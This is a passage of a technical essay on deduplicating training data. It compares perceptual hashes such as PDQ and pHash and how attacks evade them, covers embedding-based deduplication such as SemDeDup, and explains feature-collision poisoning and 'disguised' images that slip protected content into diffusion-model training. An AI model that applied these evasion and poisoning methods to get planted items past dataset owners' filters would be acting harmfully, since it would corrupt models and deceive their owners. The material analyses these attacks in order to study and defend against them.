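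This trade-off is so poor because, with the unrounded pHash, the minimum change an attacker must make grows only in proportion to the threshold T. Let δ be the change to the 32 × 32 grey image and Aδ the resulting change in the 64 strengths. The cosine transform never increases distances, so ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖. To move the hash by a distance T, an attacker must therefore change the small image by at least T, or a root mean square of T/32 per pixel. Raising T from 0.6 to 1.6 less than triples this minimum, from about 2% to 5% of the range from black to white, but increases the estimated number of false flags 37-fold, from 18 million to 660 million a day. Jain and colleagues needed changes of between 5% and 8.2% at T = 1.6, so their attack was close to the theoretical minimum.

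For a dataset owner, the rate of false matches matters more than these daily totals, because a false match removes an image from the dataset but doesn't expose anyone's private messages. At a threshold of 70, PDQ wrongly flagged about 0.02% of new images when checking them against a database of 100,000 images, and 0.11% against one of 500,000. If the rate kept growing in proportion to the database's size, a new image checked against 100 million others would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false match. The true rate may be lower, because any ImageNet duplicates that Jain and colleagues missed in their semi-automated removal would count as false matches.

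### Why a later study found PDQ robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about PDQ in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). They tested several black-box attacks on 100 ImageNet images, and the best of them succeeded on 1% of images for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA. They describe all three hashes as notably robust, which is generous for NeuralHash and hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA result.

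The studies differ on PDQ mostly because they allowed the attacker to do different things. Both measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Times the attacker may compute the hash, per image | up to 8 million | about 5,000 |
| Limit on distortion | none fixed in advance | 0.1 |
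| PDQ bits that must change | more than 70, 85 or 90 | at least 77 |
| PDQ images that evaded a match | all | at most 1% |

The studies required similar numbers of changed bits, so that can't explain much of the gap. The distortion limit explains some of it. With a cap of 0.1, 73.4% of Jain and colleagues' images would still have evaded PDQ at their highest threshold. The rest of the drop, from 73% to 1%, probably comes mostly from how many times the attacker can compute the hash, although the studies also used different attack methods and images.

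Madden and colleagues justify a black-box test by pointing out that companies keep many of these algorithms secret. They also say that slow software limited how many images and queries they could handle. Neither constraint applies to someone attacking PDQ, since anyone can run the public code on their own computer for as long as they like. Jain and colleagues' assumption therefore better fits a contributor who knows that a dataset owner uses PDQ. If the owner uses a private hash, even 5,000 queries may be too many to assume, because contributors don't usually find out whether a filter removed their items.

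Neither study tested PDQ at its recommended threshold of 31 bits. A copy whose hash changed by 40 bits would escape a filter set at that threshold, but would count as a failed attack in both studies. Evading PDQ would therefore be easier at the recommended threshold than it was in either study.

Madden and colleagues attribute some of the resistance they found to hash bits flipping erratically when an image changes slightly, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out which changes help. As a defence, they propose flipping a random tenth of the bits. This cut the best attack success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. But a tenth of PDQ's bits is about 26, which would use up most of the 31 differences the recommended threshold allows. An owner who adopted this defence would have to raise the threshold or miss many ordinary copies.

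For forced collisions, the attacker's knowledge matters even more. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* that an attacker with white-box access could give one image exactly the same hash as another for nearly every pair and every type of hash, including the hand-designed ones. According to Jain and colleagues, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer recommend keeping hash algorithms secret. With only black-box access and about 5,000 queries, Madden and colleagues never brought an image's hash within 10% of a chosen target.

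### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presents DualShield, the most recent attempt to strengthen perceptual hashes. It works with existing learned hashes without retraining them. Before an image goes online, its owner makes faint changes to it that move it further from the point at which copies would stop matching. When someone later uploads a possible copy, the matching program adds random noise to both images and compares their hashes. It repeats this many times and takes the majority result.

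Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes, counting two images as a match if no more than 20% of their hash bits differed. Two of them, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, are neural networks trained for provable robustness. Despite their names, they are not PhotoDNA and PDQ, which the study did not test. The table gives error rates, in percent, before and after hardening.

| Hash | Unrelated pairs matched | Mild edits missed | Black-box evasion | White-box evasion |
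|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 7.7 | 35.2 → 4.4 | 100 → 20.6 |
| DINOHash | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.5 → 2.8 | 15.6 → 0.0 | 100 → 14.0 |
| HybridHash | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 22.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 1.0 |
| SSCD | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.5 → 23.6 | 73.1 → 5.9 | 100 → 3.3 |
| SimDINO | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 8.9 | 16.6 → 0.0 | 100 → 43.7 |
| ViT2Hash | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 0.0 | 100 → 12.0 |
| C-PDNA | 5.9 → 5.7 | 0.8 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 94.2 → 0.0 |
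| C-PDQ | 100 → 100 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 94.7 → 0.0 |

Hardening reduced white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8% and black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%, averaged over all eight hashes. The evasion rates in the table combine three limits on distortion, about 0.045, 0.10 and 0.20 on the per-pixel scale used above. After hardening, white-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest limit, 4.6% at the middle one and 30.8% at the largest, where they also damaged the image much more.

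C-PDQ's perfect scores for black-box evasion and edits mean little, because it matched every unrelated pair before and after hardening. Most of the other hashes had no collisions, but the test used only 2,000 pairs per hash, so even a collision rate of one in a thousand could have gone unnoticed. A registry that can tolerate only one false match in ten million comparisons would need a much larger test.

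The main drawback of hardening is that it makes copies with ordinary edits harder to detect. Before hardening, these learned hashes missed fewer than 1% of mildly edited images, even though the edits included crops large enough to defeat PDQ. Afterwards, SSCD missed nearly a quarter of them, mainly the cropped and rotated ones. Hardening could easily do more harm than good for an owner whose duplicates are mostly accidental.

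DualShield also provides a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the noisy comparisons would give a match, then no added change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the match into a non-match, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and R measures the total change over all the pixels. (The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because the program has to estimate p from samples.) Sun and colleagues certified a radius of about 0.3 for every hash. This near-uniform result reflects the test more than the hashes. With σ = 0.10 and 5,000 noisy comparisons, the largest radius the method can certify is about 0.2993, which seven of the eight hashes reached on average.

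A certified radius of 0.3 is very small. The test images have 786,432 colour values, each on a scale of 256 steps, and the guarantee covers changing about 5,800 of those values by one step each. The smallest attack tested was more than 130 times larger than this radius. C-PDNA already had a certified radius of 0.2968 before hardening, yet white-box attacks succeeded against it 94.2% of the time. The certificate also doesn't cover crops or rotations, so the measured evasion rates are a better guide to how the hashes would perform in practice.

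DualShield would be hard to apply to a scraped dataset, because the owner has to alter each original before anyone else obtains it. For photographs that are already online, only the noisy comparisons can be used. On their own, these reduced white-box evasion to 43.8%, but black-box evasion only from 20.6% to 18.0%. They also multiply the computation needed for each pair, and Sun and colleagues list reducing this computation as future work.

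### Copies that look different

All these attacks and defences concern copies that a person would recognise, whereas the near-copies in Lu and colleagues' experiments look like an unrelated base image and match the original only in their features.

A diagram in Facebook's own documentation, reproduced in Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, classes PDQ, PhotoDNA and pHash as "syntactic" methods, between exact matching and "semantic" matching by machine learning. PDQ's code depends only on the coarse light and dark areas of a 64 × 64 grey image, so two pictures with different layouts will have different codes even if a neural network gives them similar features. A near-copy that looks like its base image will have nearly the same code as the base. If both are in the dataset, PDQ may match them and remove one, but the match would not reveal any connection with the original to the dataset's owner.

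A learned hash is slightly more likely to find a match, because its network might respond to the near-copy in the same way as the encoder that the near-copy's maker targeted. But developers train these networks to give similar codes to images that look alike, so there is no particular reason to expect them to catch a near-copy that looks different from its target.

Raising the threshold doesn't help either. Suppose a picture looks like a bowl of fruit but has the features of the lighthouse photograph. Its PDQ code would differ from the lighthouse's in about 128 positions, as any other fruit picture's would. A threshold high enough to flag it would also match about half of all unrelated pairs.

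## Deduplication by embedding similarity

An owner can only connect the fruit picture with the lighthouse photograph by comparing their features, as semantic deduplication does. Owners adopted the method to find accidental repeats that hashes and word matching miss, such as a product photograph that several shops have cropped or recoloured.

### How SemDeDup works

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) describe the version of embedding-based deduplication that later pipelines have copied. It first runs every item through a pretrained encoder. They used CLIP for images. For text, they used OPT, a small language model, and took its features at the last token of each document.

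The program then sorts the features into k clusters with the k-means algorithm. The algorithm starts with k centre points, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of items:

cos(x, y) = E(x) · E(y) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(y)‖)

Two items count as duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε, so a larger ε means a looser threshold. From each group of duplicates, the program keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre and removes the rest.

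Clustering saves time. Comparing every pair of images in LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned web images, would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, while using 50,000 clusters reduces this to about 4.6 × 10¹². The whole process took Abbas and colleagues about 110 GPU-hours, under 1% of the GPU-hours they used to train a CLIP model on the full dataset.

Suppose one cluster contains four pictures, with these invented similarities:

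| Picture | to A | to B | to C | to D | to the cluster's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a photograph of a lighthouse | – | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| B: a cropped copy of A | 0.98 | – | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| C: another visitor's photograph of the same lighthouse | 0.91 | 0.90 | – | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| D: a photograph of a different lighthouse | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | – | 0.80 |

The threshold decides how many of them survive:

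| Threshold | Duplicates | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | A, B, C, D | none |
| 0.95 | A and B | B, C, D | A |
| 0.88 | A, B and C | B, D | A, C |
| 0.70 | all four | D | A, B, C |

At a similarity threshold of 0.99, the program misses the cropped copy. At 0.95, it finds only that copy, but it keeps the crop and drops the original because the crop is slightly further from the centre. At 0.88, it also drops C, which is a different photograph, and at 0.70 only the other lighthouse is left.

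Abbas and colleagues found that which item the program keeps from a group of near-duplicates hardly affects the trained model. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 40% of LAION-440M classified 66.90% of ImageNet pictures correctly when the program kept either the items furthest from the cluster's centre or random ones, and 66.73% when it kept the nearest. As with MinHash-LSH, the choice matters more to an owner worried about planted items.

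The method is still in use. NVIDIA's documentation for its data-preparation software lists the same steps and credits SemDeDup. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version for video that uses 10,000 clusters and keeps whichever duplicate has the highest resolution. This version removed about 30% of the training data.

### Setting the threshold by dataset size

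Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold ε to produce a dataset of the size they wanted, rather than labeling pairs and measuring the errors at several thresholds. They ran the comparison on a tenth of the clusters with two trial values of ε, noted how much data each would leave, and interpolated to find the value that would reach the target size.

The table shows the results on LAION-440M. The last column gives the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the data left after deduplication. The model trained on the full dataset scored 68.74%.

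| Cosine threshold | Data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 79.6% | 68.80% |
| 0.97 | 72.1% | 68.93% |
| 0.93 | 63.4% | 68.66% |
| 0.876 | 49.9% | 68.27% |
| 0.835 | 39.8% | 66.90% |
| 0.74 | 19.8% | 60.24% |

Much of the duplication was the same image repeated many times. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Even the strictest threshold removed a fifth of the dataset.

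Accuracy differs by less than a percentage point across the first four rows, too little to choose between them. The score would be much the same whether the program removed true copies or merely similar pictures, and it is too coarse to reveal a few surviving near-copies among hundreds of millions of images. So although the 0.876 threshold removes half of LAION-440M, that doesn't mean half of the dataset is duplicates. Removing half of a less repetitive dataset would require a looser threshold, which would discard more distinct items.

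### Encoders for meaning and encoders for copies

CLIP's training pulls an image's features towards those of its caption, so two photographs that fit the same caption tend to have similar features. Abbas and colleagues call such pairs "semantically redundant", giving the example of two golden retrievers in different parks. They distinguish these from semantic duplicates, which come from the same source. They found more semantically redundant pairs as they loosened the similarity threshold.

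Text features behave similarly. On C4, deduplication at tight thresholds removed pages built from a template, with only a place or a name changed. At looser thresholds, it also removed advertisements for Nike shoes that shared a subject but not necessarily a template or exact wording. An owner who wants a smaller training set may be happy to lose both, but one looking for copies would count the advertisements as errors.

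Copy-detection encoders use a different criterion for duplicates. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained the encoder SSCD to treat two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. This definition counts a crop of a lighthouse photograph as a copy, but not a second photograph taken from the same spot.

SSCD builds on SimCLR, a method that trains a network on unlabelled pictures. For each picture in a batch, the training program makes two altered versions, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. The network should give these two similar features, and give everything else in the batch different ones. If images i and j are versions of one picture, the penalty is

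ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity divided by a small constant, and the sum runs over every image k in the batch except i. The penalty is small when j is much more similar to i than the other images are.

Pizzi and colleagues added a second penalty, equal to the average of −log(distance from an image to its nearest neighbour that is not a copy). The penalty rises steeply as two unrelated images come close together, so training spreads the images out. They also made the alterations more realistic, with overlaid text, emoji, heavier blur, and composites that paste part of one image into another.

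Giving the second penalty more weight made the features better at finding copies and worse at sorting ImageNet pictures into classes. The two goals conflict because a classifier benefits from having all pictures of lighthouses close together, while a copy detector needs them apart.

"A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection" reports SSCD's results on DISC2021, which has a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are altered copies of a reference. The score, micro average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a single similarity threshold, applied to every query, can find copies without false matches. The last column below gives the score after adjusting each similarity for how closely the query resembles a set of unrelated background images.

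| Encoder | Score | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| DINO, a general-purpose encoder | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| SSCD | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| SSCD, larger version | 63.7 | 75.3 |

On Copydays, an older and smaller test, SSCD scored 98.1 and the best DINO model scored 92.3. Results depend heavily on how severe the edits are, as the gap between the two tests illustrates.

None of these scores measures the share of copies a filter would catch. The closest is from an earlier training setup, where the nearest of the million references was the true source for 69.8% of copies, but that figure doesn't account for the threshold. The 75.5% from Kazempourradi and colleagues' more recent benchmark is a better guide to a working filter because it was measured at a fixed false-match rate.

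SSCD sometimes matches different photographs of the same landmark as copies, performs poorly on images made up entirely of text, and often misses a picture that fills only a small part of a collage. Pizzi and colleagues add that matching with few errors often requires a separate verification step.

### How duplicates are missed

With k-means, two nearly identical items can end up in different clusters. For example, if features are directions on a flat page and two clusters have centres at 0° and 60°, the boundary between them is at 30°. Items at 29° and 31° have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but SemDeDup never compares them because they are in different clusters. It does compare items at 5° and 29°, whose similarity is only 0.91.

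Abbas and colleagues estimated how often searching only within clusters misses duplicates in LAION-440M. For a random sample of 2,000 clusters, they also searched the 20 nearest clusters, then calculated what share of the total the within-cluster search had found. With 50,000 clusters, that share was 94.6% when the threshold kept 63% of the dataset, 90.6% when it kept 50%, and 89.0% when it kept 40%. A looser threshold counts pairs that are further apart, which are more likely to fall in different clusters.

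These catch rates count a pair as duplicates if its CLIP similarity meets the chosen threshold, so they measure only the losses from clustering. Nobody checked whether the pairs were really copies, and the total leaves out any copy that CLIP placed far from its original. The true clustering losses are probably a little higher than measured, because some matches may lie beyond the 20 nearest clusters.

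A program can reduce this loss by searching several clusters for each item. *SieveIVF* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent does this for the training data of its Hunyuan models. The researchers took four sets of 10 million images, each divided into 2,400 clusters, and located up to ten of each image's closest matches above the threshold. In three of the sets, at least half of the images with matches had all of these in the nearest cluster. In the fourth, a set of pictures of tables, half the images had a match in the fifth-nearest cluster or beyond, so searching only the nearest cluster would have missed at least one match for each of them.

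Tencent's older search examined the 90 nearest clusters for every image. SieveIVF stops once eight clusters in a row produce no match, which makes the search 4.1 to 7.6 times faster on the four sets. Hu and colleagues checked both searches against an exhaustive one that used the same features and threshold. SieveIVF found a share of matches up to 1.13 percentage points lower than the older search did, and 1.43 points lower on 100 million LAION images.

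The similarity threshold causes a second kind of miss. *CuraWeb*, which describes a two-trillion-token English web dataset from Meituan, reports how often GPT-4o judged pairs of documents at each level of similarity to be true duplicates. About a third of pairs with a similarity between 0.94 and 0.95 were duplicates, and a threshold of 0.95 would miss them. But fewer than half of the pairs just above 0.95 were duplicates, so the same threshold would also remove documents that weren't duplicates. Lowering the threshold would catch more duplicates but wrongly remove more documents, and raising it would do the opposite.

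A similarity threshold chosen for one encoder can't be reused for another. In the same test, *CuraWeb* compared four text encoders and found that the same score meant quite different degrees of similarity. One encoder, jina-v3, gave too much weight to how documents begin, and over 40% of its highest-scoring pairs were not duplicates.

Finally, the filter's encoder may represent two items differently from the trained model. Abbas and colleagues tested a version of this by deduplicating LAION-440M with two CLIP models, one trained on LAION-440M and one that OpenAI had trained on private data. Models trained on the two deduplicated datasets scored 66.90% and 66.96% on ImageNet. These scores are reassuring about average accuracy but provide little evidence about individual copies, because both encoders were CLIP models and the comparison did not check whether they had removed the same images.

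A mismatch between encoders is mostly a minor problem for accidental copies, since a crop or a re-saved file stays close to its original under many encoders. But a crafted near-copy may match its original only under the encoder its maker targeted. In Ye and colleagues' unlearning experiment, deduplication caught about half of the crafted near-copies.

### When distinct items are removed

A filter that removes pictures that merely resemble each other may not affect all kinds of pictures equally. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used SemDeDup to remove half of LAION-400M and trained CLIP models on the full and reduced datasets. Ordinary benchmark scores barely changed. On ImageNet, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses for 89.9% of pictures with the full dataset and 89.7% with the reduced one.

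They then tested how well each model recognised people in 52 categories, such as occupations, and compared the results between groups. On average, the gap between people who appeared masculine and feminine grew from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points, and the largest gap in any category grew from 30.3 to 34.6. The average gap between lighter and darker skin grew from 10.0 to 11.2 points, but the largest shrank slightly, and the gaps between age groups narrowed. Some of these changes could be noise, because they are small and the comparison seems to rest on one trained model per dataset.

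In a smaller, more direct test of what gets removed, Slyman and colleagues applied SemDeDup to FACET, a set of labelled photographs of people, ten times with different random clusters. The share of people outside the largest gender group fell from 32.92% to 31.91%, and the shares outside the largest skin-tone and age groups fell by about as much. I expect most of the removed photographs were distinct, because FACET is curated and probably contains few true copies. Removing only true copies could also change the mix, though, if people copy some kinds of photograph more than others.

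Their alternative, FairDeDup, finds duplicates in the same way, but from each group it keeps the picture closest to whichever listed description of people has had the weakest representation in that cluster so far. In the model trained on the result, the average gender gap was 10.9 points and the largest was 29.8. FairDeDup doesn't reduce false matches, so if CLIP groups photographs of two different nurses, it still removes one of the photographs.

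### CuraWeb's points system

*CuraWeb* tried to reduce the false matches. After running MinHash-LSH, its developers looked for pages it had missed, mainly those that share a template, such as tax calculators for different states. Some clusters held hundreds of thousands of these pages. A low similarity threshold would find them, but it would also remove technical documents that merely use the same vocabulary.

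Their solution was to remove documents based on points instead of a single match. Each match adds points to a document, with more for closer matches, and the program removes the document only when its total reaches 10. The table gives the points for each level of similarity. Its last two columns show how many matches were wrong when a single match was enough and how many were wrong under the points rule.

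| Cosine similarity | Points | Wrong, single match | Wrong, points rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

*CuraWeb* calls these false positive rates, but they seem to be shares of matched pairs. They can't be compared with a false-match rate, which would be far smaller.

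The program processes each cluster in batches. It first applies a strict threshold within the batch, so that only one of two very similar documents can add points to others. The remaining documents in the batch then add points to every document in the cluster that the program has not yet processed. Two matches with a similarity of 0.95 or more are enough to remove a document, as are five between 0.90 and 0.92.

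The rule cut errors at every level, by roughly half at the lower ones, but at least a fifth of the matches were still wrong. The semantic step reduced the collection from 7.97 to 6.42 billion documents. If the error rates in the table apply to this step, more than 300 million of the 1.55 billion documents it removed were not duplicates.

The step also seems to have removed more technical writing than its purpose suggests. Documents on science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up 25.11% of the collection before it and 19.49% afterwards. By those figures, it removed more than a third of them but only about 13% of everything else. Technical pages may be more repetitive, since calculators and reference tables are easy to build from templates. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether this explains the difference or whether the step wrongly removed distinct pages.

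The rule can also miss near-duplicates, and *CuraWeb* gives no catch rate to show how often this happens. A document with one near-duplicate can collect at most 8 points, so it stays in the dataset unless the strict threshold within a batch removes it. This matters little for templated pages, because each has many close neighbours. But a contributor who adds a single near-copy of a document creates an isolated pair, which the rule was designed to tolerate.

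### Checking the candidates at Tencent

A pipeline can also reduce wrong removals by treating similar features as a reason to look more closely. Tencent's pipeline searches for candidate pairs and can then check them against other information, such as text extracted from the images or the questions and answers attached to them. It groups the pairs that pass and labels the groups for later training.

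Comparing the text might help because it would separate pictures of tables that have the same layout and nearly the same features but contain different numbers. Matches are also far more common in some kinds of data than in others. About 70% of Tencent's table pictures had at least one match above the threshold, compared with 9% of its photographs of scenes containing text.

Tencent checks samples to set a separate similarity threshold for each of four kinds of data, ranging from 0.85 for web pages to 0.93 for tables and scenes. This is closer to choosing a threshold by its error rate than by the dataset size it produces. However, Hu and colleagues don't publish the samples or the error rates, and they don't measure how much the extra checks improve the result.

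They accept a few lost matches for speed because a missed match leaves only some repetition, whereas a wrong one may delete distinct data. That makes sense when the aim is to save computing time. Someone trying to keep planted items out has the opposite priority, because a single missed near-copy may be enough for the contributor to succeed. The content check could even undo a correct match. If the search paired the fruit bowl with the lighthouse because of their features, a check of what the two pictures visibly contain would find nothing in common, and both would stay in the dataset.

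## How an image can match another's features without looking like it

A picture of fruit can have the same features as a photograph of a lighthouse because an encoder discards most of the information in an image. If two pictures differ only in what the encoder discards, they have the same features, no matter how different they look to a person.

### A four-pixel example

A simple encoder might output only a picture's average brightness, where 0 is black and 1 is white. In a picture with two rows of two pixels, a flat grey with every pixel at 0.2 has the feature 0.2. So does a striped picture in which both rows are (0, 0.4). The two pictures differ by 0.2 at each pixel, or 0.8 in total, but their feature distance is zero.

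Another encoder might output the average of the right column minus the average of the left. This encoder separates the two pictures, with 0 for the flat grey and 0.4 for the stripes. It misses other differences, though, because its output is 0 for every flat picture from black to white. Even an owner who used both encoders would miss a checkerboard:

| Picture | Top row | Bottom row | Average | Right minus left |
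|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stripes | 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Checkerboard | 0, 0.4 | 0.4, 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

To tell all such pictures apart, the owner would need four independent measurements, as many as there are pixels.

Suppose a model trains only on average brightness. A filter that compares columns would let the stripes through as a new item, although the model can't tell them from the flat grey. If instead the model trained on columns and the filter compared average brightness, the filter would remove the stripes as a duplicate, although the model would have learned something different from them. To catch near-copies reliably, a filter has to measure the features the model learns from.

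Someone could easily make a near-copy in this example by starting with a checkerboard of 0.1 and 0.5, which has an average of 0.3, and subtracting 0.1 from every pixel. The result is the checkerboard in the table. It looks only slightly darker than the original, but its average now matches that of the flat grey picture. This works because the encoder responds to a small change in brightness that a viewer might overlook, while ignoring the pattern, which a viewer would notice at once.

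### Why real encoders leave room for this

The near-copies in Lu and colleagues' experiments target the encoder of a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed to train image generators. The encoder is one of two networks in an *autoencoder*. It compresses an image into a *latent*, and the other network, the decoder, redraws the image from that latent. The latent is used as the image's features here, and the generator trains only on latents.

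The text-to-image model that Rombach and colleagues describe compresses a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 values to a latent of 4,096, or 48 times fewer. Even if each latent value takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^131,072 latents for 2^1,572,864 possible images, so many images must share a latent. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) notes that encoding discards most fine detail, which the decoder then has to put back.

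But nearly all of those possible images look like random noise, so counting them doesn't prove that a recognisable picture of fruit has the same latent as a picture of a lighthouse. Proving that requires steering the fruit picture's features to match the lighthouse's while keeping the fruit recognisable.

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* explains how this can work. Near any image x, an encoder E behaves almost like a linear function:

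E(x + Δ) ≈ E(x) + JΔ

Here Δ is a small change to the pixels, and J is a table of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. To a first approximation, an encoder that turns 196,608 values into 4,096 has at least 192,512 independent directions in which a small change has no effect on the features. In other directions, a tiny change in the pixels moves the features a long way. A near-copy depends on the insensitive directions to look different from the original and on the sensitive ones to bring its features close. With CLIP-type encoders, the researchers could make any image they tried match another's features through changes too small to see.

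The encoders in latent diffusion models are also very sensitive. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined three tools that add faint changes to artwork so that image generators can't imitate it. After normalising the two scales, they found that the encoder's outputs, called latents, could move about ten times as far as the pixels had. The *denoiser*, the part of the model that learns to generate, was much harder to disrupt. Its predictions remained reasonable even when they altered the latents directly, with a limit nearly ten times as large as the one for pixels. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also describes the encoder as the vulnerable component.

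Classifiers can discard even more, because they only have to name what is in a picture, not redraw it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that could run backwards (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018). Its last layer contained 1,000 numbers that determined the class and many others that did not affect it. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

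The classifier performed about as well as standard networks at the time, with an error rate of 29.5%, and Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in an ordinary network that can't run backwards. They blame the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to choose the right label but doesn't require it to represent everything that matters about the object.

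### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, the 2018 poisoning method that Lu and colleagues later adapted. To make a classifier mislabel a target image t, the attacker takes an unrelated base image b from another class and looks for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

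where f(x) is the picture's features just before the classifier's final layer. The first term pulls the features towards the target's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the base. The number β sets the balance between them.

The four-pixel example can be solved exactly. If f is average brightness, the target is flat grey at 0.2, and the base is the checkerboard with an average of 0.3, the solution is to subtract 0.1/(1 + 4β) from each pixel. With β = 0.01, the average falls to about 0.204, almost matching the target. With β = 1, it falls only to 0.28, because the second term penalizes changes to the base more heavily.

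Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the base is a photograph of a dog. The crafted picture still looks like a dog, so an honest person labels it "dog", but it lies among the fish in feature space. To fit the label, the classifier has to extend its "dog" region to include the crafted picture, and the target fish next to it usually ends up in the same region. The attacker doesn't change any labels, but the crafted picture's label still differs from its neighbours' labels, and nearest-neighbour defences look for this mismatch.

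This reasoning assumes that f stays fixed during training. That was realistic in 2018, because developers often kept a large pretrained network unchanged and trained only a new final layer. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 trials with pictures of dogs and fish, each with a different target and a single crafted picture. All of them succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2%. The success rate was this high partly because the dataset was small. With 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, the final layer could fit every picture, including the crafted one. Shafahi and colleagues say that other tasks would not generally have a 100% success rate.

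A single crafted picture failed when every layer of a smaller network was retrained. Training adjusted the early layers until the picture's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. In one test, the attack needed about 50 crafted pictures to succeed about 60% of the time. These were made from different base pictures, and each had a faint overlay of the target, so they do contain some of the target's visible content.

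Deduplication would not have helped against the single picture, because its target was a test image and the training set contained no original for a filter to match. The group of 50 might be easier to catch, because all of them were made to match the same target and so should have similar features under the targeted encoder. Shafahi and colleagues did not test this.

### From classifiers to image generators

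Latent diffusion made the fixed encoder common again. Rombach and colleagues present it as an advantage that one autoencoder, trained once, can serve many different generators. During training, the program adds random noise ε to an image's latent z, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise. The training loss is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

where z_t is the latent after t steps of added noise and ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. The image itself appears nowhere in this formula. If two images have identical latents and the same caption, the denoiser learns exactly the same thing from both.

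Lu and colleagues used this to adapt feature collision. For a protected image c and a base image b, they look for a disguise x that minimises

αD₁(b, x) + D₂(E(c), E(x))

D₁ measures the difference in appearance, using both pixel values and local structure, and D₂ is the straight-line distance between latents. This is the 2018 objective with a different measure of appearance and the generator's own encoder in place of f, but it serves a different purpose. The classifier attack relies on a picture whose label conflicts with its features, whereas a disguise needs no label and only has to give the generator the same latent as the original.

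### What the disguises taught a generator

Lu and colleagues used *textual inversion* to find out what the disguises contained. This tool usually learns a new concept from three to five pictures. It keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts only the numbers that represent a made-up word, until prompts containing that word produce pictures like the examples. Anything the word adds to the output must therefore have come from the examples' latents.

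They trained it on disguises alone, in three tests:

| Test | Protected images | What the disguises looked like | What the generator then produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | four photographs of a water bottle with a letter "A" added | the same photographs, without the letter | the letter "A" |
| Content | three of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* paintings | a simple drawing of a house on a blurred background | sunflowers |
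| Style | three pictures in the style of *The Starry Night* | the same scenes as watercolours | pictures in the style of *The Starry Night* |

When Lu and colleagues trained the tool on the base images instead, the protected material didn't appear, so the disguises must have supplied it. However, the images only stood in for copyrighted works, and style isn't generally copyrightable. The evidence is also mostly generated pictures, whose resemblance readers must judge for themselves, and there is no score for how often the tool succeeded.

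A second experiment used DreamBooth, which changes the generator's weights to teach it a particular subject. After training on disguises of five pictures, the generator reproduced what the original pictures showed. It could still draw an astronaut riding a horse about as well as before, so an owner wouldn't notice anything wrong from its ordinary output.

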